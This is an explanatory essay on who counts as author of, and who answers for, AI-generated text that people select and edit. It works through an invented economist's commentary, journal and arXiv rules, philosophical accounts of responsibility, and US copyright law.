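# Authorship and responsibility for AI-generated text that people select and edit

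## What curating AI text involves, and what being its author can mean

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in response to written instructions. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used such programs to draft news articles, research papers, speeches and letters that they publish under their own names. Before publishing, they usually give the model notes, ask for changes, compare drafts, rewrite sentences and approve a final version, with or without checking the facts. Here, curation means all of this work, and the signer is the person whose name goes on the result.

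Readers have long assumed that the person named on a text had the idea, wrote the words, deserves the credit and is responsible for errors. With AI text that someone has selected and edited, these can't always be assumed to be true of one person, and editors, philosophers and lawmakers disagree about which matters most. Newspapers, academic journals and political campaigns all publish such text, under different rules and with different stakes.

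An invented case illustrates the differences. An economist at a city university, who is also standing for the city council, believes that households should pay for water by the litre instead of through a flat annual charge. She gives a chatbot this thesis and half a page of notes and asks for a 900-word commentary. Over an afternoon, she sends twelve prompts and gets four drafts. She picks the third and rewrites nine of its forty-five sentences. In one of the sentences she leaves alone, the model has written that households in cities with metered charges cut their water use by 23 per cent within a year. No study found this, and the model made up the figure. The same commentary, with this claim still in it, then appears as an opinion piece in the local newspaper, as a commentary in a policy journal and, with a salutation added, as the candidate's open letter to voters.

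### From notes to sign-off

The signer has the most control at the start. The economist decides the thesis, the readership, the length, and which facts go into her notes. The model determines whatever the notes leave open, such as the order of the points, the example in the opening paragraph, and which objections get an answer. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a position paper on accountability in work that people share with AI, points out that a person may write every sentence of a text whose central angle came from a model, and that a model may generate most of a text while carrying out a plan the person had already formed. Ye also cites Kim and colleagues, who traced influence through the turns of such collaborations. Their findings suggest that AI has limited influence on the overall direction and more on small decisions, which users do not always recognise.

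After the notes, the economist writes twelve prompts. Prompts are the user's main means of control, but they are imprecise. *DimSteer* (2026), a paper on tools for steering the style of AI drafts, reviews research on the "gulf of envisioning": people find it hard to anticipate what a model can produce and to turn a vague wish into an instruction that works, especially when the wish concerns tone or rhetoric. The economist's prompts are therefore partly instructions and partly guesses.

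What she asks for also matters. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 native English speakers write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in half an hour, with a chat window open to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Before each new prompt, participants rated how confident they were of completing the essay on their own and how much they trusted the model. Confidence tended to fall from turn to turn, and trust to rise. People whose confidence kept falling were more likely to tell the model to edit the text directly. They also ended up with less authorship, measured both by their logged use of the model's output and by how much they felt the essay was theirs. Those whose confidence dipped and then recovered asked more often for review and feedback. The study found an association, which doesn't establish whether direct editing lowers confidence or whether people who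 already doubt their draft are more likely to ask for it. Either way, the number of prompts is a poor guide to who composed the text, because a writer can send many prompts asking only for criticism and still do the composing herself.

Choosing among drafts is difficult. *DimSteer* notes that users have to compare versions, find the differences, and infer how a prompt led to each one. Comparing drafts also only brings out what differs. The economist might reject two of the four drafts for their tone and never notice that all four rest on the same argument about fairness, or that none mentions large families, who would pay more.

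People start to feel that a draft is their own when they rewrite it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied that feeling in 81 people. Each wrote some short personal pieces alone, such as wedding vows or an apology, and produced others by editing a draft that OpenAI's o4-mini had generated from their notes. The researchers then used software to compare the styles of the texts. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's unassisted style by about half a standard deviation. Yet the edited texts were still closer to the model's style than to the person's own, by 1.43 standard deviations, and they resembled one another more than the unassisted texts did. Even so, participants thought the edited pieces represented their style just as well as the unassisted ones. The drafts were only about 150 words long and participants had to edit for at least two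 minutes, so a columnist who spends an hour on a commentary may get further, though the economist who rewrote nine of forty-five sentences probably did not.

Checking facts is a different sort of work, because nobody can do it from the text alone. In that experiment the participants supplied the details themselves, so that they would only have to fix the style, but the economist's draft contains claims that were never in her notes. The other steps don't catch the 23 per cent figure, because it supports her thesis, the sentence is well written, and none of her prompts concerned it. To catch it she would have to look for the study and fail to find one. Some tools now do part of this work. *CoWriter* (2026) describes a system in which a lead AI agent drafts paragraphs with citations, checks the drafts against the goal, verifies the citations, and asks the user to review and approve the text.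 The user can step in and write at any point, but one who never does so only approves the text.

The signer has complete control only at approval, since nothing appears without it, but approving a text can take just a second. Ye would make approval more demanding by having institutions identify the judgements that somebody must be able to explain, endorse and, if necessary, correct. Ye's candidates for journalism include factual framing, the interpretation of sources and the risk of publishing. The economist could pass such a test on her thesis but not on the statistic.

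Control varies this much from one step to the next, and even from paragraph to paragraph, so simply stating that a writer used AI tells readers little. Xexéo (2026) makes this criticism of current disclosure practice in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, and proposes describing a whole document or single paragraphs by form, how the text came about and how someone evaluated it, with intent, control and traceability as further headings. Under this scheme, a paragraph that the economist rewrote and read closely would have a different record from the one with the invented figure.

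### Four questions inside "who wrote this?"

*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) shows that writing a text down is neither sufficient nor necessary for being its author. Copying out the Bible makes nobody its author, and one author of a scientific paper may supply guidance and ideas while another writes the text. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes modern authorship as a status that identifies where a work came from, allocates credit and blame, and provides a basis for rights of ownership and recognition. Fields differ over who earns that status, so Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, count as creators whoever meets the authorship criteria of their own field. For curated text, it is more useful to consider these functions of authorship separately.

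Who composed the words is a question of fact. In the water-charges piece, the model composed thirty-six sentences and the economist nine. A chat log could prove this, and the answer is the same whether the text appears in the newspaper, the journal or the open letter.

Credit, the recognition that comes with being named as author, depends far more on the venue. The journal commentary goes on the economist's list of publications and may count towards a promotion. The newspaper piece earns her a reputation as someone who can explain water pricing. Hardly anyone admires a candidate for the prose of an open letter, so the candidate has less credit to lose. Credit also need not match blame. Klenk reports an influential argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that a writer who relies on AI is open to blame if things go wrong but does not deserve corresponding praise if they go well.

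Answerability for a text is the duty and the ability to explain and defend its claims. Someone can get credit for a text they cannot defend, or lose credit for one they can, and Ye gives an example of each. A peer reviewer, a scholar who assesses a paper for a journal or conference, may submit objections that a model generated and be unable to explain them, while remaining formally responsible for the review. In Chinese newsrooms, Xiao and colleagues found that journalists were reluctant to tell coworkers they used AI, because others might take it for laziness or weak editorial rigour. A journalist in that position may understand and stand behind every line and still lose credit once the AI use comes out.

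Liability, the legal exposure to penalties or damages, has its own rules. A newspaper can owe damages for a libel that an outside contributor wrote. Liability also depends heavily on whom a false claim injures. An invented figure about household water use injures nobody in particular and would probably not expose the economist or the newspaper to damages. If the model had generated a claim that the water company falsified its meter readings, both might face a defamation suit, though the economist's lapse would have been the same.

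Philosophers disagree about what it means to be responsible for something. Gary Watson separated two kinds of responsibility in 1996, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry recounts, and Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argues for the three named in its title. Conduct is attributable to people when it expresses what they care about, and it invites admiration or disdain for their character. Shoemaker's example is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her love reflects on who she is, but it would be pointless to demand her reasons for it.

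Answerability concerns judgement. A person is answerable when others can ask for and assess the reasons for what the person did. In another of Shoemaker's examples, George ignores his wife Martha's hints every year and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, for their anniversary. She can fairly ask why, and she is disappointed in him. A person who is accountable is also liable to sanction, including expressed anger, for flouting a demand that defines the relationship. When Martha discovers that George has been having affairs, she swings a golf club at him. In a later book, *Responsibility From the Margins*, Shoemaker ties accountability to a person's regard for others. Talbert (2016), reviewing the book, stresses that on this theory someone can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another.

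Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. If Martha finally lost her temper about the carnations, Shoemaker would seem to have to say that George had become accountable, even though nothing about George or his conduct had changed. Smith thinks the two stories differ in how serious the failing is. Smith also treats legal punishment as a separate matter that may have its own conditions, which is a good reason to keep liability apart from other kinds of responsibility.

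The disagreement matters less for the invented statistic than it might seem, because on both accounts it makes sense to ask the economist for reasons. The figure reveals nothing about her character, since she did not think of it, but a reader can ask why she relied on it and why she did not check it. Smith holds people answerable even for many unintentional omissions, on the ground that what we overlook generally reflects what we think matters. So "the model wrote that sentence" explains how the figure got there but does not excuse her. She still cannot defend the claim, which is the other half of answerability for a text, because there is no evidence behind it.

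### Signers who did not write

People put their names to other people's words long before language models existed. The sociologist Erving Goffman supplied the standard vocabulary for this in *Forms of Talk* (1981), which divides the everyday notion of a speaker into separate roles. The animator physically produces the words. The author has selected the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who stands behind them. Someone talking off the cuff is usually taken to fill all of these roles, while a clerk who reads a deposition aloud in court is only its animator. In one of Goffman's examples, an interpreter translates a speech as the speaker delivers it. The interpreter utters the words and the speaker commits to them, but often somebody else wrote them.

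Curated text fits this scheme well except on the question of authorship. The economist is plainly the principal, since the commentary states her position. Whether she is its author depends on what "selected" means. She selected the sentiments, and she also picked one draft over three others, which is a way of selecting words. But Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, paraphrases Goffman's author as the entity responsible for constructing the words and sentences, and on that reading she is the author of only nine sentences. Much of the dispute over AI and authorship is about whether choosing words can count as constructing them.

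Older arrangements divided writing, credit and responsibility in different ways, and people mostly accepted them. A speechwriter writes the speech, the politician gets the praise and the criticism, and audiences broadly know this. A ghostwriter is paid to turn interviews into a footballer's memoir, and the footballer's name goes on the cover. The journalist who writes an unsigned newspaper editorial gets no credit, and the newspaper stands behind it. Goffman had this kind of case in mind when he remarked that principals often speak as "we". In the sciences, the head of a laboratory may set the question, raise the money, comment on drafts and be listed as an author without writing any of the paper, although medical journals' criteria also require a hand in drafting or revising.

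In all of these cases, a person found the words. If a speechwriter had made up the 23 per cent figure, the candidate could have asked where it came from and then sacked the speechwriter. The economist has no such person to question or sack, and her chat history would show which prompt came before the figure but not where the figure came from. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025), a review of research on collaborative writing, observes that only the human writers can answer for the consequences of a text they produced with AI. It also cites an experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which suggestions of whole paragraphs made the writing better and faster but left the writers feeling less ownership of it.

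## The view that whoever signs a text answers for all of it

In research publishing, an AI system cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. The people who sign the paper therefore answer for all of it, including the invented statistic and any other text a model composed. Medical journals apply this rule, as do the American Mathematical Society (AMS) and arXiv, the online repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review.

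The part about responsibility is older than chatbots. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes authorship guidelines that many scientists outside medicine also follow. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author has to meet all of them:

1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
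2. drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approving the final version;
4. agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

People who only raised the money, supervised the group in a general way or corrected the English do not qualify as authors and belong in the acknowledgements.

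Until August 2013 there were only three conditions for authorship. *Authorship*, a paper from a network of journal editors, traces the fourth to cases in which some authors could not or would not answer inquiries about possible misconduct, or denied any responsibility for it. The committee wanted the people who took credit to be available when something went wrong.

The committee excludes chatbots because they cannot be on hand in this way. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors and publishers, took the same position in February 2023. According to COPE (2023), AI tools cannot take responsibility for submitted work and, because they are not legal entities, cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The AMS has adopted that statement and reprints it in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. arXiv's leaders had already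 given the practical reason that a program cannot agree to the site's terms and conditions, as infoDOCKET's *AI* (2023) reported.

Both committees hold people responsible for what they produce with AI. COPE holds authors fully responsible for a manuscript, including the parts an AI tool produced. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section from January 2026, makes humans "ultimately responsible" for the accuracy of anything they generate with AI, because the output can sound authoritative and still be wrong, incomplete or biased. The same principle applies to reviewers and editors. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that authors should review and edit the output, be able to assert that it contains no plagiarism, attribute every quotation, and never cite AI-generated material as a primary source.

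### Why one person should answer for everything

The case for the rule starts from how people use the name on a paper. Readers use it to find someone they can question, and hiring committees use it to award credit. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* treats the two uses as inseparable, and borrows Rennie and Flanagin's remark that responsibility is the other side of the coin of academic credit. If the economist could list the commentary among her publications and disown the thirty-six sentences that the model composed, she would have an incentive to let the model write the riskiest claims. Universities have been slower than journals to put the principle in writing. A search in September 2024 found authorship guidelines at 145 leading American research universities, and only 61 of them explicitly connected credit with accountability.

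The signer is also the person best placed to catch the error. A referee who reads the commentary's forty-five fluent sentences cannot tell which facts the economist supplied. The economist knows, or could find out in a few minutes, that the 23 per cent figure was not in her half page of notes.

The rule also spares editors from having to determine which sentences a model composed, which they usually cannot do. A person's and a model's contributions can be hard to separate, as in Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, connected Schnell's question about detecting AI text to statistical decision theory, proposed structures and titles, and generated portions of the early drafts. Schnell chose the problem, checked the literature, corrected mathematical errors, rewrote most sections and made the final decisions. Schnell still rejects the word "coauthored" and writes that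 "mixed provenance need not imply mixed accountability". Mathematicians have long used algebra software such as Maple for calculations on which a whole analysis depends, but they do not list it as an author, because the mathematician interprets the output and accepts responsibility for the claim.

The distinction between contributing and being an author matters most when the best idea comes from the model. The Morning Star reported that a group of physicists felt ChatGPT had made the key breakthrough in their paper on gluons, a type of subatomic particle, and wanted to list it as an author. arXiv does not accept language models as authors, so ChatGPT is not listed. The physicists can tell readers where the idea came from, but they have to defend it themselves.

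The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany and colleagues, is the most categorical version of the rule. It grew out of a conference of mathematicians at Leiden University, has been endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, and has more than 2,600 signatories. Under the declaration, responsibility for the correctness of arguments and results, and for complete and accurate citation of earlier work, "remains exclusively with the human authors". The sixteen members of the working group also reserve credit for humans, partly because a machine can't answer questions and partly because, they argue, AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. Models often return results without citing the people whose work they combine, so an author who uses one has to try to find those people and state in the paper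 where the search failed.

Formal proofs are a somewhat difficult case for this view, because a computer can check them without human oversight. A mathematician might then sign a correct proof that nobody on the author list could have found. But Alper and colleagues point out that errors can enter when translating between the computer's encoding of a concept and the human one. Somebody still has to make sure that the theorem the computer checked is the one stated in the paper, and a signer can reasonably be expected to answer for that.

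Christoph Sorger, the union's secretary general, did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence of the declaration, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*.

### arXiv's penalty for unchecked text

In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty for submissions containing "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a language model gave them. Dietterich (2026), who chairs arXiv's computer science section, reminded authors in a thread on X that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, whatever tool generated them. Such a rule does little if authors can ignore it without consequence. Authors may still use a model for drafting, editing or analysis, as The Next Web explained.

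Dietterich's examples of such evidence are references to works that do not exist and chatbot comments that the authors forgot to delete, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note that the data in a table are illustrative and need replacing with the real numbers. Anyone can confirm these without guessing who wrote which sentence, and an author who had read the paper carefully would have removed them.

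According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv uses a detection algorithm to identify suspect submissions, and readers can file complaints about papers already online. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that a moderator must flag the problem and a section chair must confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a penalty. Authors can appeal.

A first offence brings a one-year ban. According to Dietterich's announcement, arXiv will then take further papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. This is a heavy condition, since arXiv exists to circulate papers before peer review. By July it sounded milder, when Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that authors can request reinstatement after the suspension, and that arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension. Typically, three such papers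 are enough to lift the restriction. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, noted that Dietterich had set out the penalty in a thread and not on a formal page of arXiv's site, but advised researchers to treat it as real because Dietterich had also explained the policy in an interview with *Nature*.

Dietterich justifies so severe a penalty by saying that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". This is a reasonable inference, because looking up a reference takes a minute, and a signer who skipped that has probably skipped harder checks too. But a paper without such evidence may be just as unchecked. Tay distinguishes fabricated references from real ones that do not support the sentence they are attached to. A database search can show that a cited paper exists, but someone has to read the paper to find out whether it supports the claim.

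Few of the critics object to the principle, but they doubt that it can be enforced. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, cites an estimate that authors will post thousands of manuscripts with invented references on arXiv every year, and asks whether arXiv plans to ban all those authors. Its staff would have to judge each case and respond to the appeals. If they pursue only a few, Richardson argues, the risk of punishment may be too low to change anyone's behaviour. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, over twice the 2020 figure, and Sigurðsson describes a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators. New detection tools help only a little, since they take work to test and install and soon go out of date as AI tools change and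 authors adapt.

Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, welcomes the ban because research has many rules and few ways of enforcing them. She expects it to affect mainly paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to would-be authors. She and Richardson may both be right. An author whom arXiv never catches is still responsible for a false reference, so Richardson's objection does not refute the principle. It does weaken one argument for the principle, that holding signers responsible will make them check the text.

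Selective enforcement could also be unfair. When one user predicted that arXiv would go easier on people from prestigious institutions, Dietterich agreed that the detection software and the moderators could be biased, and invited researchers to study this.

The Decoder reported worries that people could abuse the rule by falsely listing someone as a co-author. Sigurðsson answered that arXiv holds co-authors jointly responsible only if they consented to being listed, and that adding a name without the person's knowledge is itself major misconduct. If the offending paper came from a team of thousands, arXiv would not suspend them all. It would rely on the collaboration to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main sanction, though arXiv might also suspend that person. This is sensible, but it departs from the rule as Dietterich stated it, in which every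 signer takes full responsibility for everything.

### Papers that nobody can answer for in full

The philosopher Neil Levy had already based an argument on collaborations of this kind in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024). He takes COPE's term "responsibility" to mean answerability, and agrees that an AI cannot answer for a paper. But many human authors cannot either, he argues, so answerability can't be what distinguishes them from the AI.

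A data analyst may contribute something indispensable to a clinical study but understand little of its hypothesis. In what Levy calls radically collaborative research, even the lead author often doesn't understand both the overall argument and how each component supports it. Some sciences depend on models that developed over time in ways nobody can now reconstruct. AI systems already do work that would earn a person co-authorship in some fields, such as raising objections to an argument and drafting replies to them. If the ICMJE's conditions exclude AI, they also exclude a great many people now listed as authors in medical journals, including, Levy adds, some journals that belong to the ICMJE.

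Levy sees three solutions. Journals could drop accountability as a condition and name anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution, but then AI systems may already qualify. They could apply ICMJE's conditions strictly and move other contributors into a lesser category, "authorship-lite", but then much of the most important research would have no authors. Or they could ask authors to answer only for their own contributions. This would change current practice least and would still exclude AI, because a model cannot answer even for its own part.

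Levy's argument therefore shows that two common beliefs conflict: that every author answers for the whole paper, and that the author lists of today's big studies are broadly correct. It does not show that machines should be authors.

Whether ICMJE requires this much depends on its fourth condition, which is hard to interpret. Pär Segerdahl, of the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics at Uppsala University, summarises an article in which Helgesson and Eriksson found three possible readings. The harshest makes every author responsible for fraud anywhere in the paper, even fraud they knew nothing about. A milder reading obliges all authors to help investigate once somebody suspects fraud. Helgesson and Eriksson prefer a third, under which authors must also start an investigation themselves if they become suspicious while the research is still going on.

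Levy rejects a reading close to the milder one as too easy to satisfy, because a research coordinator who took no part in the research could set up procedures for checking it. This objection seems weak, because an author must meet all of ICMJE's conditions, and the coordinator would still fail the first, which requires a substantial contribution to the work.

Helgesson and William Bülow made a similar case in a reply to Levy, which The Ethics Blog describes. They hold that nobody can be responsible for an entire study, sometimes not even its first author. Authors answer for the part they have the insight and competence to judge, and if they suspect irregularities elsewhere, they have to speak up and see that someone looks into them. Some guidelines already require little more than answering for one's own part. *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers* reports that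 the Council of Science Editors holds authors accountable for the parts they did themselves and expects them to be aware of what their collaborators contributed. On these terms, Levy's data analyst remains an author and the AI does not become one, but this drops the simple rule's requirement that co-authors answer for every word.

### Answering claim by claim

The local standard does not settle what answering for one's own part requires. A biologist who asks a model to interpret a set of measurements, and pastes the interpretation into her section of a paper, has contributed that section and signed it. In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) argues that responsible authors also need "authorial warrant" for each claim in their contribution, meaning the capacity to understand, justify and defend it. Without sufficient access to the reasons behind a claim, a signer is responsible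 for it in name only.

In practice, the author must be able to reconstruct the reasoning without treating the model's output as sufficient justification. The biologist must be able to explain why the measurements support the interpretation and why she prefers it to other readings, even if she could not have produced it unaided. Mirończuk uses Levy's option of local responsibility to explain why AI is excluded from authorship, because a model cannot hold warrant for any claim, however small its part.

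How much an author has to check depends on how they use the model's output. Mirończuk calls delegation routine when the model does work that doesn't ordinarily affect the author's judgement, such as formatting or language editing. Delegation becomes cognitive when the author uses the output to decide what to claim or how to support it. The same task can be either. Asking a model for possible references is routine if the author doesn't treat the list as complete and assesses every source independently, but cognitive if the author lets the list determine which literature is relevant.

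Researchers may delegate cognitive work to a model, but each task needs a suitable check. Code needs tests and comparison with reference data, while an interpretation needs to be considered alongside alternatives. Conceptual framing is the most delicate case because a model that frames the research question also influences what will count as evidence, and Mirończuk wants researchers to ask themselves whether the question is still theirs. Even language editing needs a comparison of versions, in case a smoother sentence has a different meaning.

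This answers Levy on the exclusion of AI but leaves part of the original problem unsolved. A large study's main conclusion usually combines many people's work, and each of them may have warrant for a component while nobody has warrant for the combination. Local warrant would then cover every part of the paper except the claim that most readers care about. A team could give someone the job of understanding how the parts fit together, but Levy argues that in some research nobody has that understanding.

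Finding out who has warrant is also hard. Mirończuk acknowledges that nobody can infer it from a form that authors fill in at submission, and an author who would lie about using AI could also lie about checking its output. A better test is to question the author, in a thesis defence, in the exchange with reviewers, or live without the model's help. Mirończuk presents these as proposals that nobody has yet validated, and they would take far more of an editor's time than searching a bibliography for nonexistent works, which journals and repositories already struggle to do.

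### The journal version of the commentary

The economist signed her journal commentary alone, so the difficulties about large teams don't arise. Her contribution is the entire text, so answering for her contribution means answering for all of it.

It is less clear whether she is the commentary's author under ICMJE's conditions. The thesis is hers, she approved the final version, and by signing she agreed to be accountable. The remaining condition is that she drafted the work or reviewed it critically. She drafted nine sentences and let an invented figure through in one of the other thirty-six, which is poor evidence of a critical review. If she fails this condition, the commentary has no author, since the model cannot be one. An editor is unlikely to reach that conclusion, because ICMJE leaves it to the authors to determine who qualifies. In practice, her signature would settle the matter.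 *Authorship without writing* takes a more generous view of work like hers. It compares people who use language models, under certain conditions, with senior scientists who guide a project and vouch for it without writing any of the text.

Suppose a reader writes to ask her for the study behind the 23 per cent. COPE's position rules out blaming the chatbot, and the fourth condition requires her to make sure the question is answered. She can do that by searching for the study and, when she fails to find it, asking the journal to publish a correction, but she still has no evidence for the figure.

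By Mirończuk's standard, she went wrong before she signed. The figure supports her thesis, so relying on it was cognitive delegation and required a source check, which she did not make. Asking the model to shorten one of her own sentences, then confirming that the meaning was the same, would have been routine. The objections that the commentary answers fall somewhere in between, because the model selected them but she may be able to explain why they are the ones that matter. A referee could test this by asking why the commentary never mentions large families.

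If she had also posted the commentary on arXiv, she would probably have escaped punishment. An unsourced number is not incontrovertible evidence that she failed to check a model's output, since people also misremember figures and make them up. If the model had attached a reference to a nonexistent study, the same false claim could have led to a one-year ban.

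## The view that directing and vetting a model makes a person the author

A journal would probably accept the economist's signature without asking whether she had done enough to earn it. In *Authorship without writing*, the bioethicists Clint Hurshman, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp ask what a person who uses a language model has to do to count as an author. They conclude that someone can be the author of a research paper without writing a word of it, provided that she directed the model and checked what it wrote.

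### Professor Smith and Professor Jones

In their example, Professor Smith runs a large research grant and employs a postdoctoral researcher, Charlie. She gives Charlie the basic idea for a thesis, a rough structure for the argument and some representative citations, and Charlie writes a draft. Smith evaluates it carefully and suggests improvements. After Charlie makes the changes, Smith reads the paper again to confirm that the argument is good, the citations are accurate and the paper adds something to the field. She then signs it as senior author, the usual term in many sciences for the person who guides a project and is listed last.

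Professor Jones does the same things in the same order, except that she uses a language model in place of Charlie. She signs as sole author and states what she and the model each did.

The argument is short:

1. Smith counts as an author of her paper.
2. If Smith counts as one, Jones must count as one too.
3. So Jones counts as an author of the paper she signed.

To support the first premise, Hurshman and colleagues cite the ICMJE's conditions for authorship, which Smith meets because critical review can take the place of drafting. They also cite current practice, such as a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccines in the journal *Anaesthesia* that had more than 15,000 co-authors, most of whom cannot have written any of it. To support the second premise, they suppose that Smith and Jones give identical instructions, receive identical drafts and send back identical comments. If authorship depends on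 what a person contributed to a paper, then either both are authors or neither is.

The conclusion concerns only who counts as an author, so a journal could accept it and still discourage people from writing papers this way. It also does not make the model a co-author. A reader who finds the conclusion absurd can instead argue that if Jones is not an author, neither is Smith, and a great many researchers should be removed from papers that now list them as authors. Hurshman and colleagues would accept that outcome too, as long as the rules treat the two professors alike.

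### What might separate them

A lay reader may think Smith is not the author simply because Smith wrote nothing. Hurshman and colleagues reply that authorship in research has become a technical status that recognises many kinds of work, and that a rule requiring every author to write would deny authorship to thousands of people who collected and interpreted data. This is a good reply for large scientific projects but, as they acknowledge, a weaker one elsewhere. In law, people generally assume that each named author wrote some of the text, and in poetry and literary prose finding the words is much of the work. A newspaper commentary seems closer to these cases than to a vaccine study. So even if the argument is sound, it might make the economist the author of the journal version but not of the newspaper version.

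Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, raises a sharper form of this doubt about software. Suppose a model inserts a division by zero into a university's enrolment program, a developer approves the change without reading it closely, and the program fails when a student tries to enrol. The developer may have set the objective, chosen the model and guided its revisions, but the model produced the faulty expression, and reviewing it did not change that. Jones could answer that her review changed the paper, since the model rewrote passages in response to her comments. That reply works for the passages she commented on, but Camargo's objection still applies to everything she read and left alone.

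Another worry is that Charlie the postdoc learns from working for Smith, while Charlie the model gets no career out of working for Jones. If professors stopped hiring postdocs, junior researchers would lose training, publications and perhaps jobs. The reply, which seems right, is that this might justify discouraging professors from replacing postdocs with models but has no bearing on what Jones put into her paper, and that researchers who cannot afford assistants might benefit. But the comparison also raises a problem about credit, because Charlie the postdoc is first author of Smith's paper and Smith is last, whereas Jones did the same amount of work as Smith and is both first and last author of hers. Hurshman and colleagues concede that this might seem unfair. They see it as a practical reason to include the model in the author list, but they don't commit to a policy, and the journals'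 rules forbid it.

Another objection is that the output is unreliable. They cite a 2023 study in which only 7 per cent of the references in medical papers by ChatGPT were real and accurate, while 47 per cent did not exist. Newer models make far fewer such errors, but the risk remains. They reply that checking is part of what makes someone an author. A person who did not draft a paper becomes its author by reviewing it critically, so a careless user is not an author. Jones probably has to check more than Smith, because she can't rely on the model to avoid stupid mistakes. She may also have to vouch for the whole paper, because the model cannot be held responsible for its part. They suggest that if she does all this, she may be more of an author than Smith.

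This is the most persuasive of their replies, but it makes authorship depend on how carefully someone read a draft. The economist who let the invented 23 per cent figure through and a colleague who checked every claim would both sign as authors, and nobody could tell from the published text which of them had read carefully.

One objection starts from Paul Grice's theory of communication, in which people communicate by intending an audience to grasp their meaning and to recognise that intention. A model that predicts the next word arguably has no such intention, so its text may have no author. Hurshman and colleagues answer that Jones supplies the intention when she prompts deliberately, reviews the result and accepts it as what she wants to say. She is probably less of an author than someone who wrote the whole paper alone, so she should disclose what she did.

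The answer shows that the paper means what Jones means, but people can also mean what someone else wrote. If two hundred academics sign an open letter that one of them wrote, each of them stands behind it. In Goffman's terms, Jones's assent makes her the principal. If anything also makes her the author, it is the research convention in the first premise.

### Distant writing

The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes a similar claim about fiction, where Hurshman and colleagues are most cautious. In *Distant Writing* (2025), he describes authors who work as designers, having a language model generate a narrative while they keep creative control through precise prompts and repeated refinement. The name plays on "distant reading", Franco Moretti's term for studying literature in bulk, often by computer, instead of reading each book closely. He thinks distant writing expands human authorship and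 does not replace it.

The comparison with design has one advantage over the comparison with Smith, which is that it doesn't depend on the customs of laboratories. People call an architect the author of a building without asking who laid the bricks. But an architect's drawings leave the bricklayer few choices that matter to the design, whereas half a page of notes leaves a model thousands. Floridi's account is therefore most convincing when the plan is detailed and the designer keeps rejecting what doesn't fit it. The economist designed the thesis of her commentary, but the model chose its answers to objections and she accepted them.

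### What American copyright law protects

In American copyright law, a person who supplies only ideas and instructions is not the author, because copyright protects the way a work expresses an idea, not the idea itself. The US Copyright Office applied this principle to AI in guidance of March 2023, where it compared prompts to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. In January 2025 it examined different kinds of curation in a longer report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*.

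The Office concluded that, with the tools then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output. A prompt conveys what the user wants, and the system determines how to express it, differently each time. One of the report's examples is a long, detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe reading a newspaper, which still left many features of the picture to the system. In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times does not help because, like rolling the dice again, it gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. Choosing one finished output from several doesn't count as authorship either.

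People can still have rights in curated text in three ways. They keep the copyright in their own material, such as a paragraph they fed to the model, where it remains perceptible in the output. They can protect a creative selection and arrangement of generated material, as the editor of an anthology can. And they can protect their own changes if those are original enough. The Copyright Office examines each case separately.

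Elisa Shupe tested this view when she applied to register the copyright in a novel she wrote with ChatGPT. The US Copyright Office first refused, then registered her as the author of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the generated text. *Wired* explained in 2024 that this would stop someone from copying the whole book without permission but would leave its individual sentences unprotected.

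Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, named a machine as the sole author of an image. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that American copyright law requires a human author, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court refused to consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he had raised it too late. It also did not decide how much a human must contribute. Jason Allen's lawsuit in Colorado raises that harder question. Allen says he used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning image with the generator Midjourney, and he sued in 2024 after the Copyright Office refused to register the image unless he gave up any claim to the generated parts.

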